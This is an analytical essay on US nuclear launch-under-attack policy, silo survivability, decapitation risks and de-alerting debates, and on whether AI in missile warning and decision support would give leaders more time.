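When Congress was deciding where to put the new MX missile, it asked its technical advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to compare the options. The agency's report, *MX Missile Basing* (1981), found that relying on launch under attack would cost billions of dollars, while the alternatives, such as hiding 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, would cost tens of billions. Launch under attack is therefore cheap compared with building missiles that can survive an attack, but it is no cheaper than leaving the same missiles off alert.

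Von Hippel's more important objection, in *The Author Responds* (2024), is that if 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea do not deter an enemy, a policy of launching silo missiles early will not either. He believes the Pentagon keeps the policy because planners have assigned a target to every warhead and want to cover all the targets.

Costlow also defends the safeguards. Each launch control centre, and the aircraft that can take over from them, can send an order that blocks a launch, and the Air Force regularly looks for ways someone might fire a missile without permission. Von Hippel replies that these measures protect against an unauthorised launch, while his concern is a president who authorises one by mistake.

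### What an attack would leave

The most detailed public test of the empty-silo argument is a simulation that Montoya and Kemp described in War on the Rocks. They used published data on missile accuracy and silo hardness to model four Russian attacks on the 400 American silos that hold missiles. In the first three, Russia aimed one, two or three warheads at each silo. In the fourth, it fired all its deployed ballistic missiles, including those on trucks and submarines. They simulated each attack 10,000 times.

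The smallest attack used 400 warheads and left 205 American missiles, plus or minus nine. The largest used 1,386, with three on each of 214 silos and four on each of the other 186, and left 102, also plus or minus nine. The smallest attack therefore destroyed 195 missiles, and the 986 additional warheads in the largest destroyed only about a hundred more. In the largest attack, Russia would have used more than four warheads for every American missile it destroyed, and each of those missiles carries one warhead.

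Montoya and Kemp deliberately favoured the attacker by assuming that every Russian missile and warhead worked and that no explosion disrupted the warheads arriving after it. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Scientific American, 1983) had already argued that planners exaggerated the danger to the silos because they overlooked such uncertainties.

However, the margin of nine covers only chance variation between runs. Fewer missiles would survive if Russian warheads are more accurate, or American silos weaker, than in published estimates. Lowther and Williams accept that destroying the force would be very hard today, but object that Russia would probably build well beyond New START limits before attacking and could then strike the silos with a smaller share of its arsenal.

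The loss looks even smaller when submarines are included. Montoya and Kemp estimate that American submarine missiles carry about 1,000 warheads. If a president launched all the silo missiles on warning, the silo and submarine forces together would supply about 1,400 warheads. If the president waited, between 1,102 and 1,205 would remain, or 14 to 21 percent fewer. These totals exclude bombers.

### What the survivors would be for

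Montoya and Kemp go further and argue that the United States might have more weapons per target after the attack than before it. They count 126 Russian missile silos and 12 bases for mobile missiles, bombers and submarines. If planners aim at two points on each base and send two warheads to each silo and each of those points, they need 300 of the 400 silo missiles. The other 100 would be for leaders, industry and other military sites. After an all-out Russian attack, the 300 weapons would no longer be needed because Russia would already have launched its missiles. The 102 surviving missiles would cover the remaining targets.

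This works only for the all-out attack. If Russia fired 400 warheads and held the rest back, most of its missiles would still be there, and the United States would have 205 silo missiles to use against them. Even in the all-out case, Russia's three bomber bases would remain targets, since the simulated attack used only ballistic missiles. By the same rule, attacking them would take 12 warheads, slightly more than the survivors could spare.

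Launching sooner probably would not destroy the missiles Russia held back. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), Garwin said that a country that had struck first would certainly put its remaining weapons on launch under attack. An American ICBM would take thirty minutes to arrive and a submarine missile perhaps ten or fifteen, so those weapons would have been launched before either arrived. Russian commanders would have as much reason to launch whether the American missiles left before or after the first explosion in the United States.

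Waiting would matter more for targets that can move. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that after a surprise attack, a prompt American reply could destroy other Soviet military forces before they dispersed from their bases. It found no important target that would appear only later, so any purely military difference favoured launching early. An early launch would make the retaliation more effective, but as Montoya and Kemp note, just as many warheads would explode on American soil either way.

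### Would the president retaliate anyway?

Montoya and Kemp claim that the option to launch on warning makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. This assumes that a president would certainly retaliate after an attack.

The Office of Technology Assessment was less sure. It wrote that whether the United States would choose to retaliate "cannot be said on the basis of the forces deployed". If Russia destroyed many silos but spared the cities, a president who had waited would know this, and would also know that retaliation might bring an attack on the cities. A president who decided earlier, with the silo missiles about to be lost, might be more willing to launch. Most players in Weiner and Kütt's simulation did launch under a deadline, but the simulation had no comparison group without one.

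If deadlines do push presidents towards launching, launch under attack makes retaliation against a real attack more likely, and Montoya and Kemp are wrong that it matters only in a false alarm. But the same pressure would act on a president looking at a false warning, so this point only partly helps defenders of launch under attack.

Waiting would not necessarily tell a president much more about an attack, which weakens one common argument for it. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that, after even a small attack had disrupted communications, the sensor reports from the first few minutes might remain the most complete information available for a long time. Waiting would still show whether any warheads had arrived, which is what matters most in a false alarm.

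### An order that never arrives

The strongest argument for launching early is that an attack could destroy the people and communications needed to order retaliation. Submarines and surviving silo missiles are no use if nobody can tell them to fire. In the 1980s Blair and the political scientist John Steinbruner, both at the Brookings Institution in Washington, argued that this command system was more vulnerable than the missiles. In *Strategic Command Redefining Nuclear Threat*, a review of Blair's book on the subject, Grier reported that as few as 250 Soviet warheads might effectively destroy American nuclear command and control. An attack on the silos would need far more.

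Analysts call such an attack "decapitation". Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked on the 1981 study and later became defense secretary, described the public argument about decapitation in Carter (1985). Some people said an enemy could decapitate the United States and leave it unable to retaliate, which is a reason to launch early. Others said that relying on launch under attack could lead to disaster if the sensors were wrong.

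A simple formula shows when launching early would help. Let *r* be the chance that the United States could and would retaliate after absorbing an attack. Let *a* be the chance that a president would order a launch on warning and that the order would get through in time. If the two chances are independent,

chance of retaliation with the option = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

and the option adds *a* × (1 − *r*). The numbers below are illustrative.

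| Illustrative attack | Retaliation if the president must wait | Chance of a launch on warning | Retaliation with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos only, command intact | 99% | 50% | 99.5% |
| Command destroyed, but with ample warning | 70% | 50% | 85% |
| Command destroyed by nearby submarines | 70% | 10% | 73% |

The option adds almost nothing in the first case, which is the one Montoya and Kemp have in mind, but a good deal in the second. The third is probably closer to a real decapitation attack, because missiles from nearby submarines would leave a president the least time to act. That short warning was one reason Pentagon analysts in 1981 rated the prospects of a launch under attack as poor.

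Blair came to believe that the command system's weakness undermined both policies. He wrote in *Loose Cannons* (Blair 2020) that retaliation after an attack "leans precariously on a vulnerable command system", and that launch on warning was infeasible and unsafe because of flaws in the command and warning systems. In *Launch under Attack*, Steinbruner (1984) treated the pressure to adopt launch on warning as a symptom of growing instability in the nuclear balance. If they were right, the remedy would be a command system that could survive an attack, or orders given in advance. Either would raise *r* and so reduce what a president could gain by launching early.

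### Explosions that come before the silos are hit

The Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 study examined the decapitation problem minute by minute for a future system that the country would rely on, with better sensors and command aircraft than existed then. The office thought engineers could make such equipment extremely hard to disrupt. It also saw no important threat in the "pindown" attack that Strategic Air Command's planners had feared in 1968, which would require hundreds of megatons a minute for 15 to 20 minutes. The difficulty was making sure that someone with authority to order a launch could always reach the system in time.

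In the hardest case, Soviet ICBMs and submarine missiles launch at the same time, and some of the submarine missiles are aimed at Washington. By the fifth minute, satellites and coastal radars show that the capital is under attack. If there is no procedure for reaching the president at once or replacing a president who has been killed, the American launch fails. If there is one, the president chooses a response and stays on the line until Washington is destroyed at about the tenth minute. Two minutes later, a command aircraft receives confirmation of the explosions from detectors that the study suggested mounting on satellites. The aircraft sends the launch order at the fifteenth minute, and the silos are empty when Soviet warheads hit them at the thirtieth.

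The launch in this scenario would almost satisfy Phillips's rule. The crews fire after nuclear weapons have exploded on American soil but before the silo missiles are destroyed. The president decides on the basis of a warning, but a false warning would not lead to a launch if the aircraft's crew had instructions to fire only after a confirmed explosion. If the enemy strikes the capital first, waiting for a detonation therefore need not mean losing the silo missiles.

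An attacker could avoid confirming its attack with an early detonation by timing all its warheads to land together. It would then have to delay its submarine missiles, and leaders would have perhaps twenty minutes, while the ICBMs were in flight, to board aircraft or give orders in advance. An attack on the silos alone would leave the leaders alive to order the submarines to fire. Unless the leaders wasted the warning time, the attacker could not both paralyse the command system and delay the first explosion until it was too late to save the silo missiles. These timings assume that the detectors and aircraft work, and that the president answers the call.

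The study listed procedures for when the president does not answer, which it called potentially "unpalatable". The president could choose responses in advance and let the crews of command aircraft carry them out unless told otherwise. Encrypting the instructions, and even setting only the probability of each response, could make the plan harder for spies to discover. Alternatively, the crews could have authority to launch, perhaps with the president able to disarm the missiles in flight. Unless a launch required a confirmed explosion, any of these procedures would let a false alarm start a war without the president's involvement.

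The study also allowed that the country might accept failure in this case. An enemy willing to destroy the American government would be starting a total war, and the submarines and bombers might be enough to fight it. But those forces need orders too, so relying on them addresses only the loss of the silo missiles. Winnefeld's delayed response is meant to address the problem of orders, and it does not require anyone to fire within half an hour.

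### How safe are the submarines?

All these calculations depend on the submarines surviving. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment found no scientific basis for predicting that the Soviet Union would learn to find them, though it could not rule it out. The Arms Control Association (2018) still saw no foreseeable threat to them and concluded that an enemy could not prevent massive retaliation even if the United States had no ICBMs.

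Lowther and Williams are less confident. They note that a Soviet submarine collided with the USS *James Madison* in 1974 while trying to follow American submarines out of their base in Scotland, and they expect underwater drones and faster computers to make hiding harder. Conventional cruise missiles could also destroy submarines in port and bombers on the ground, because bombers have not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991.

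Lowther and Williams's evidence is strongest for submarines in or near port, and they describe submarines as survivable once they reach their patrol areas in the deep ocean. But they say that only a small portion of the submarines is at sea at any time, while von Hippel counts about 1,000 warheads at sea. If half of those 1,000 warheads were lost in port, launching the silo missiles early would leave 900 warheads to use, and waiting through the largest simulated attack would leave 602. Waiting would then mean losing a third of the force instead of a fifth.

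Montoya and Kemp reply that the United States could reinstate launch under attack if its submarines became vulnerable. That is reasonable only if Washington learned of the vulnerability in time, and a rival who could track submarines would try to keep that secret. But to use this ability, the rival would have to sink several submarines in different oceans at nearly the same moment, or the first losses would warn Washington.

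Lowther and Williams expect an attack to begin with strikes on the warning satellites, the radars and the command system. Launch under attack depends on those sensors, so it would then be of little help. Montoya and Kemp ask whether officers who had lost the satellites would fall back on radar alone, which would give them less time and weaker evidence. A president who had decided to wait for a detonation would not have to decide whether to rely on radar alone.

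Lowther and Williams also warn that Russia could attack in waves, using satellites after each one to find the silos that had survived, but they say this would be possible only if the missiles were off alert. Under a rule like Phillips's, crews could fire the surviving missiles soon after the first explosion, so few would still be in their silos when a second wave arrived.

### Russia and China together

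Most of these arguments date from a time when only one country could threaten the American silos. Kroenig and Rosenstein argue in *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* that the United States will soon have to deter two rivals with arsenals as large as its own. They cite an official forecast that China could have as many deployable warheads as the United States by the mid-2030s, and a congressional commission's view that forces able to deter Russia may not be enough to deter China at the same time. They also want the United States to keep targeting enemy nuclear forces, partly to limit the damage an enemy could do.

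Adding China's roughly 320 silos to Montoya and Kemp's arithmetic, at two warheads each, would take 640 warheads on top of the 300 for Russia, for a total of 940. If the president launched every silo missile on warning, covering those targets would leave 460 of the 1,400 warheads for everything else. A president who waited out an all-out Russian attack would have 1,102 warheads and no Russian missiles left to aim at, so covering China's silos would leave almost the same number, 462. If Russia attacked with only 400 warheads and kept the rest, a president who waited could lose up to 195 warheads that planners would want.

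But launching early would also use up a reserve. A president who fired all 400 silo missiles at Russia would have none left for China, while one who waited would still have 102 to 205. Russia would have a similar problem, because firing all its ballistic missiles would leave it with little to deter China.

Another danger is that ICBMs fired from the central United States at China would fly over Russia. A study for the Carnegie Endowment (2022) included this risk among the issues for the future ICBM force. If a president launched the missiles on warning of a Chinese attack, the United States would have almost no time to convince Moscow that they were going elsewhere, and Russian doctrine permits a nuclear response to reliable warning of missiles heading for Russia. Submarines could fire at China from positions that kept their missiles from crossing Russian territory.

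Kroenig and Rosenstein's near-term remedy would itself increase the number of warheads the United States could lose by waiting. They recommend putting additional warheads on the Minuteman missiles, which carried three each during the Cold War. If all 400 carried three again, the 102 missiles that survived the largest simulated attack would carry 306 warheads, but the attack would destroy 894 instead of 298. An attacker would gain more from each silo it hit, and a president would be under more pressure to launch before the missiles were destroyed. Kroenig and Rosenstein also suggest restoring submarine launch tubes that the United States disabled under New START, which would add warheads without increasing that pressure.

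The United States would need fewer warheads if it aimed to destroy less in retaliation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Optimal Deterrence* recommends that it stop targeting enemy nuclear forces, command systems and leaders, and concentrate on conventional forces and the industry that supports war. In Montoya and Kemp's count, this would remove the need for 300 of the 400 silo missiles against Russia and for all 640 warheads against China's silos. Submarines alone could then cover far more than the remaining targets. Kroenig and Rosenstein would reject that change because they think authoritarian leaders value their nuclear forces and their hold on power more than their populations.

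## Would missiles taken off alert be riskier in a crisis?

Nobody can launch a disabled missile on a false alarm, but a government that expects war will want to make its missiles ready to launch again. From outside, this looks much like preparing to fire them. If two rivals have both taken their missiles off alert, each may also rush to restore them for fear that the other will finish first and attack. Opponents of de-alerting call this a re-alerting race, and it has been American officials' main argument for keeping missiles ready.

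Barack Obama campaigned on working with Russia to take ballistic missiles off "hair-trigger alert", according to NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear risks. In 2010 his administration decided against it because lower alert rates might give "an adversary the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". Outsiders have had little chance to check that reasoning. Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) reviewed the earlier studies for the United Nations' disarmament research institute in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*. They found that almost none had analysed the race to re-alert, and that any such analyses seemed to be secret.

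### A race between unequal countries

Suppose that countries A and B each keep 100 missiles in silos, all off alert. A needs 12 hours to restore its missiles and B needs 36, and none of a country's missiles are ready before then. Each notices the other's preparations after two hours. If B waits until it sees A start, A's missiles will be ready at hour 12 and B's at hour 38. For the 26 hours in between, A could attack and B could not fire back.

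If A waits for B to start, A begins at hour 2 and finishes at hour 14, 22 hours ahead of B. A can therefore wait without falling behind, but B cannot. Even if B started first, A would notice, overtake it and face a half-armed country that seemed to be preparing for war. B needs a 24-hour head start to finish no later than A, so it has a reason to hide what it is doing.

For a country that waits until it sees its rival start,

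hours exposed = own restoring time + delay in noticing − rival's restoring time

and waiting is safe if the answer is zero or less.

| Restoring time | Delay in noticing | A exposed if it waits | B exposed if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 12 hours, B 36 hours | 2 hours | Not at all | 26 hours |
| A 12 hours, B 36 hours | 30 hours | 6 hours | 54 hours |
| 24 hours each | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
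| 24 hours each | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |

Matching the time each country needs to return its missiles to alert helps a great deal, but the country that starts first still leads by however long the other takes to notice. The longer the missiles take to restore, the more closely the two times need to match. A 10 percent difference leaves a gap of 2.4 hours if the missiles take a day to restore, and nine days if they take three months.

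Suppose each country also has 20 warheads on submarines at sea that the other cannot find. A could still destroy B's silo missiles during the 26 hours, but B could answer with 20 warheads. B can then wait, as long as the prospect of 20 warheads on their cities deters A's leaders. The submarine crews could take a week to restore their missiles if they could do it at sea. If they had to fetch warheads from a port, A could destroy the port first, and B would again have no way to answer if it lost its silo missiles during the 26 hours.

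### Ford's longer clock

Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, makes the fullest case against de-alerting in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), a Hudson Institute paper. He argues that critics of launch on warning count only the minutes between a warning and the first impact. He also counts the days or weeks of a crisis before a leader feels forced to do something that could convince the other side an attack is coming. In his view, a president whose missiles are always ready can leave them alone, while one whose missiles are off alert may have to order them back on alert early, when the order would do the most damage. A shorter version, *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* (Ford, 2010), describes the two camps as "just talking about different relevant time horizons".

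His model is the summer of 1914. German war plans required a quick victory before the larger Russian army finished mobilising, so one country's mobilisation almost amounted to a decision for general war. The comparison fits A and B in the first version of the example, where the side that finishes first wins. It fits much less well once both have submarines at sea, because no army in 1914 could be sure of destroying its enemy's cities after losing the opening battles.

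Ford adds that restoring missiles to alert creates targets. An enemy could attack the depots where the warheads are stored, the roads to the silos or the submarines waiting in port, possibly with conventional weapons. He also points out that governments sometimes raise alert levels as a signal, as the United States did in October 1973 to deter Soviet intervention in the Middle East war. If both countries' missiles were off alert, a rival could hardly tell such a signal from preparation to fight.

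### What inspectors and satellites could see

A country can safely keep its missiles off alert only if it would notice its rival's preparations in time. Outsiders could see slow steps, such as clearing a silo lid, far more easily than quick ones, such as resetting a safety switch, as is also true of de-alerting. Inspectors could also count the warheads in a depot. Ford expects problems with a proposal to remove electrical parts called inverters from submarine missiles, because a crew might be able to put them back at sea.

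He thinks taking missiles off alert is risky whether or not rivals can verify it. If a rival can see missiles being put back on alert, it will quickly race to re-alert its own. If it can't, neither side will trust the other, and both will be tempted to keep some missiles secretly ready. In the worst case both cheat, each believes that the other has not, and one attacks a country that can fire back at once. Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, made a similar argument to Congress in 1999. He said that many de-alerting measures were unverifiable, and that re-alerting after verifiable ones such as removing warheads "could very easily set off a dangerous chain of events".

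Early detection weakens the objection to visible measures because it shortens the lead a country gains by re-alerting first. In the example, where both countries need 24 hours to restore their missiles, noticing after two hours instead of twelve cuts that lead from twelve hours to two. A government that expects to detect re-alerting quickly has less to lose by waiting. Close monitoring could produce false alarms, for instance if a maintenance convoy looked like the start of re-alerting. But a government could respond by beginning to restore its own missiles, which is dangerous but leaves hours to discover the mistake.

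The danger from cheating depends on what the hidden missiles could destroy. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in 2012 that Russia would need 943 warheads to attack the American nuclear forces, and they thought it highly unlikely that a state could secretly ready a force large enough for a disarming strike. However, a few warheads could destroy submarines in port. According to Ford, Blair conceded that storing warheads in a small number of depots might tempt an attacker with a small hidden force. Using a few large depots would make cheating easiest to detect through inspections, but it would also give an attacker the most to gain from hiding a few missiles.

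The two countries also have fewer ways to check each other's missiles. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit the other country's missile bases and confirm how many warheads a chosen missile carried. Those inspections stopped in March 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. Any new agreement on alert levels would have to restore inspections or rely on satellites.

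### The race that already exists

Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a "straw man" because both countries already plan to ready more forces in a crisis. The United States would send more submarines to sea, load its bombers and disperse them to other airfields. Russia would move mobile missiles out of their garrisons and into the forests. Each could read the other's preparations as a sign of attack. Blair made the same charge in a Hoover Press essay, calling the existing postures "prone to break-neck re-alerting during a crisis".

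Keeping missiles on alert does not prevent a race to ready more forces in a crisis, but this doesn't show that such a race is as dangerous as one to put missiles back on alert. Today a country that is slow to ready its extra forces still has hundreds of warheads it can fire immediately, so its rival gains little by finishing first. Ford notes that Blair himself once argued that forces already on alert, together with weapons an enemy could not destroy, would make a crisis more stable.

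Kristensen and McKinzie therefore rely more on a second argument, that even a successful first strike would be too risky. They imagine two countries with ten silo missiles each and ten warheads on every missile. One returns its missiles to alert first and fires two warheads at each enemy silo, giving a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, leaving about a 40 percent chance that at least one missile survives and can attack ten cities.

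That result depends on the attacker holding back 80 of its warheads. If it fired four at each silo, and each pair succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one missile survived would fall to about 2.5 percent. The real figure would be higher because warheads arriving close together can disrupt one another, but a leader might still find the odds tempting. The temptation comes from missiles with many warheads, since one of them can destroy several missiles in their silos. If each missile carried a single warhead, ten missiles could attack only five silos with two warheads each.

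The two researchers also estimated what would survive if every American and Russian strategic weapon were off alert and one country struck by surprise. About 88 warheads would be left on American silo missiles, or 37 on Russian ones. They calculated that 37 warheads of 300 kilotons each could cause more than 115 million casualties in American cities. If the surviving missiles could be fired, they would surely deter a rational attacker. But crews would first have to reach each surviving silo and restore its missile to alert, after hundreds of nuclear explosions nearby. If the warheads were in depots, the silos might survive but have no warheads to launch. The estimate is much less reassuring about silo missiles than about submarines.

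### Keeping a reserve at sea

Keeping submarines at sea answers the race argument better than any calculation about silos. Kristensen and McKinzie conclude that submarine crews don't need to be ready to fire within minutes, as long as enough boats are safe at sea. Britain already does something close to this. After its 1998 defence review, it kept one submarine on patrol, where an enemy could not find it, with missiles that would need days of notice to fire. The same review rejected proposals to end the patrols or store the warheads ashore, because sending a submarine to sea during a crisis could escalate it.

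A reserve can also make staggered re-alerting safe. If missiles return to alert gradually, neither country is ever fully armed while the other has nothing. If both need 24 hours to restore their missiles and the second starts two hours after the first, the first would lead by only about eight missiles in every hundred. Gradual restoration helps less if one country restores its missiles faster. At hour 12 in the original example, A would have all 100 missiles ready and B about 28. A could aim at those 28 silos, and B's leader would again be under pressure to launch on warning, in the middle of a crisis.

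Kristensen and McKinzie propose starting with part of each force, taking two thirds of the Minuteman missiles off alert along with Russia's SS-19s, an older silo missile. By their 2012 count, the United States would still have 660 warheads on alert instead of 921, and Russia 700 instead of 893. Neither could disarm the other, and both would gain practice at inspection. This first phase would protect against a race to put missiles back on alert but, like the early stages of the Global Zero commission's phased plan, would do little about false alarms.

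*One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2011) tested a more complete plan by simulating nuclear exchanges many times with random variation. The simulations divided smaller American and Russian arsenals into a first group of single-warhead silo missiles, which crews could ready in hours, and a second group of more varied forces. Each side also had limited missile defences. Valery Yarynich, a co-author and retired colonel who had worked for the Russian General Staff, argued at a UN panel that both countries could lower alert levels significantly without making a crisis unstable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations*. McKinzie worked on both the simulations and the 2012 study, so the two are not independent.

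The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that if the United States removed launch under attack from its war plans, it would have no reason to put silo missiles back on alert in a crisis, so there could be no race to re-alert. This is certainly true if only the rule changes, because crews would have no missiles to restore. It is less certain if the missiles are also disabled, because a president might want them back to send a signal or to keep the option of a quick limited strike, and Moscow could not be sure that the new rule would survive the crisis.

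### Ford's alternative

Ford would keep the ability to launch on warning but try to make leaders less likely to use it. His main proposal is a command system that could survive a large attack, so that a president could ride it out and still order retaliation. He thought this had become more realistic as arsenals shrank, because an attack would involve fewer warheads. The number of Soviet or Russian targets in the American war plan had reportedly fallen from about 16,000 in 1985 to 2,500 in 1995. This argument weakens if arsenals grow again.

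Ford also favoured missile defences. A president who could shoot down one or two missiles would have less reason to fire back at an apparent attack of that size, such as the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Defences would help little against an apparent mass attack like the alarm of November 1979, and Ford admits that a very effective defence might tempt its owner to strike first. He wanted the two governments to share warning data as well. Clinton and Putin had agreed in 2000 to set up a joint centre for this, but disputes over legal liability, among other things, delayed it for years.

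These measures would lengthen a crisis without requiring anyone to restore a missile to alert, but they would not change the final minutes. A president who believed a large false alarm could still launch. A survivable command system would also make de-alerting safer, because the submarine reserve depends on it. Blair also recommended such a system, and the Obama administration promised in 2010 to strengthen command and control to give the president more time.

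### Little experience to go on

American bombers have been off daily alert since 1991. NATO lengthened the readiness time of its nuclear-capable fighters in Europe from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. Kristensen and McKinzie say that none of these steps proved destabilising. But missiles stayed on alert the whole time, so neither side had to fear being disarmed while it made its bombers and fighters ready again.

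The bombers do illustrate another risk. In August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the United States by mistake, and nobody noticed for 36 hours. The head of the Air Force's review panel traced the loss of focus on nuclear work to 1991. Ford infers that crews who rarely handle nuclear weapons may make more errors when they suddenly have to handle them in a crisis, though he thinks money and training could prevent this.

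Governments have also raised readiness during crises. In 1962 the United States put more bombers and submarines on alert in response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the crisis ended without a nuclear launch. On 27 February 2022, three days after invading Ukraine, Russia's president ordered its deterrent forces into a "special mode of combat duty". The United States left its alert level unchanged and postponed a Minuteman test flight. Ford could argue that American leaders could stay calm because their missiles were already on alert. His critics could reply that the submarines at sea would have allowed the same restraint.

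## Does AI in warning and planning give leaders more time?

A government that keeps its missiles on alert could still give its leader more time by speeding up the work that comes before the decision. In Blair's timeline, satellites detect an attack in the first minute, but the president does not start deliberating until the tenth. Supporters of artificial intelligence (AI) think software could do part of that work faster and catch more false alarms. Most of their proposals are for decision-support software, which filters data, assesses threats or suggests options for a human who decides. Much of it would use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. AI would probably save a few minutes, but faster missiles or hastier procedures could cancel that gain.

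### What is running and what is only planned

American officers already use computers to combine data from different sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion. US Space Command runs a system that does this with data from warning sensors on the ground and in space, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, written questions and answers from October 2025. That description does not mention machine learning. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) calls the present systems semi-automated and notes that people still interpret the data.

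STRATCOM's leaders have given few details about AI. Correll, then the nominee to lead the command, told the senators that adding "non-traditional" sensors to the warning network would make warnings more accurate, but he did not say that AI would assess their data. At the Omaha conference in August 2026, he said the Pentagon was integrating AI while it modernised its nuclear forces and command system, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had analysed nuclear AI two years earlier, say they think it is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although engineers are using AI to protect nuclear command networks against cyberattack.

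Plans for missile warning in general are more specific. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose software that would fuse video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence into alerts with confidence scores. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* requires results within five seconds of the data arriving, and ideally within two. Analysts would use the alerts, and automated command systems could receive them directly. The invitation covers space and missile threats broadly and does not mention nuclear warning. Companies had until 24 September to reply, so the software is at best a prototype.

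In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. In July 2026 it announced a partnership with the AI company Camgian on air and missile defence, and BAE has a similar partnership with Scale AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). Senior officers also see a key role for AI in commanding Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

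The Chinese evidence consists mostly of technical papers. Richter and Tom describe how researchers from the missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, designed a system that combines data from several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. In 2017 and 2018, other military researchers proposed AI models that combine different sensors' measurements of a missile into a single assessment. Staff of the Air Force Early Warning Academy studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. These papers show what researchers want to build, but not what Chinese warning officers use.

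| Use of software | Public evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fusing American warning-sensor data | In service, with no public sign of machine learning |
| Protecting American nuclear command networks with AI | Under way |
| Removing false missile tracks with machine learning | In development for the US Space Force in 2024 |
| Fused alerts with confidence scores | Requested from industry in September 2026 |
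| AI in the command system of Golden Dome | Planned |
| Chinese recognition of missiles from fused data | Research papers only |
| Preparing nuclear strike options with AI | A possibility, with no known announcement |

### Where software could save minutes

The best argument that AI gives leaders more time is that it could shorten the minutes officers now spend working out what the sensors have detected. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) gives a timeline close to Blair's, in which analysts use satellite data in the first four minutes to establish where a missile came from, what kind of booster carried it and how it is climbing. Software could compare the missile's infrared signature with recordings of earlier launches almost at once. Northrop's program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi adds that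 software could look for odd patterns in the readings that point to a broken sensor.

Officers made similar checks by hand in November 1979 and June 1980, which took them minutes. Even a program without machine learning could have flagged both faults within seconds by continuously comparing the command posts' screens with each other and with the sensors.

Checking alarms faster may help more than giving the president more time to decide. In the two-clock model, with Blair's seven minutes to decide and officers who need 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, about 14 percent of alarms outlast the deadline. Adding three minutes to the decision time cuts that to 6 percent. Keeping the seven minutes but helping officers resolve alarms in two minutes on average cuts it to 3 percent. These figures assume that software speeds up the hard cases as much as the easy ones. That is doubtful, because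 faults that nobody has seen before are hard for officers and are also the ones software is least prepared for.

Software could also improve the president's briefing, which lasts about a minute in Blair's timeline. A program might update the expected deaths for each prepared strike option or remove options whose targets have moved. It could also show how many warheads would survive if the president waited, which would reduce use-or-lose pressure more than another strike option would. Its designers would decide whether to include that information. In Weiner's survey experiment, more people declined to launch when the list of options included not launching. Software that ranked only strikes would leave that option out.

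AI can save little time in the other steps. Officers spend roughly minutes four to nine getting the president and advisers on the line, and better pattern recognition does not speed that up. It also cannot help a radar detect a missile that is still below the radar's horizon.

### Three minutes saved, ten minutes lost

If software saved three minutes of assessment but an adversary deployed a weapon that arrived ten minutes sooner, leaders would have seven minutes less. Three minutes is a generous estimate of the saving, because analysts spend only about three minutes on the satellite data.

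Wright and Fetter describe a weapon that could do this. A fractional orbital bombardment system sends a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it completes an orbit. The Soviet Union deployed one from 1968 and began dismantling it in 1982. China tested something similar in 2021, although no state is known to have one in service. An ordinary ICBM would take about 30 minutes to reach Washington from the closest Russian missile field, while a warhead in orbit at an altitude of 120 kilometres would take about 18.5. Wright and Fetter estimate that an orbital attack would leave American leaders roughly 10 minutes between the alert and the explosion, instead of 20.

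The table subtracts assessment and launch from the flight time, as in the opening section, using Blair's figures and Marsh's slowest case.

| Case | Blair | Marsh, slowest case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ICBM | 27 − 10 − 10 = 7 | 30 − 10 − 6 = 14 |
| Software saves three minutes | 27 − 7 − 10 = 10 | 30 − 7 − 6 = 17 |
| Missile arrives ten minutes sooner | 17 − 10 − 10 = −3 | 20 − 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Both | 17 − 7 − 10 = 0 | 20 − 7 − 6 = 7 |

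The president ends up with seven fewer minutes on either set of estimates. On Blair's estimates, the order would come three minutes too late without the software, and with it the president could give the order in time only by not deliberating at all.

Even against an ordinary ICBM, the three extra minutes help less than they appear to, because they all come before the radars report. In Blair's timeline the radars report between minutes 10 and 15, and software that completes the briefing by minute 7 doesn't change that. A president who insisted on radar confirmation would still have between two and seven minutes to act on it before the deadline at minute 17. The president could use the extra time to get advisers on the line or ask officers to call the sensor sites, but would have only satellite evidence to consider during it.

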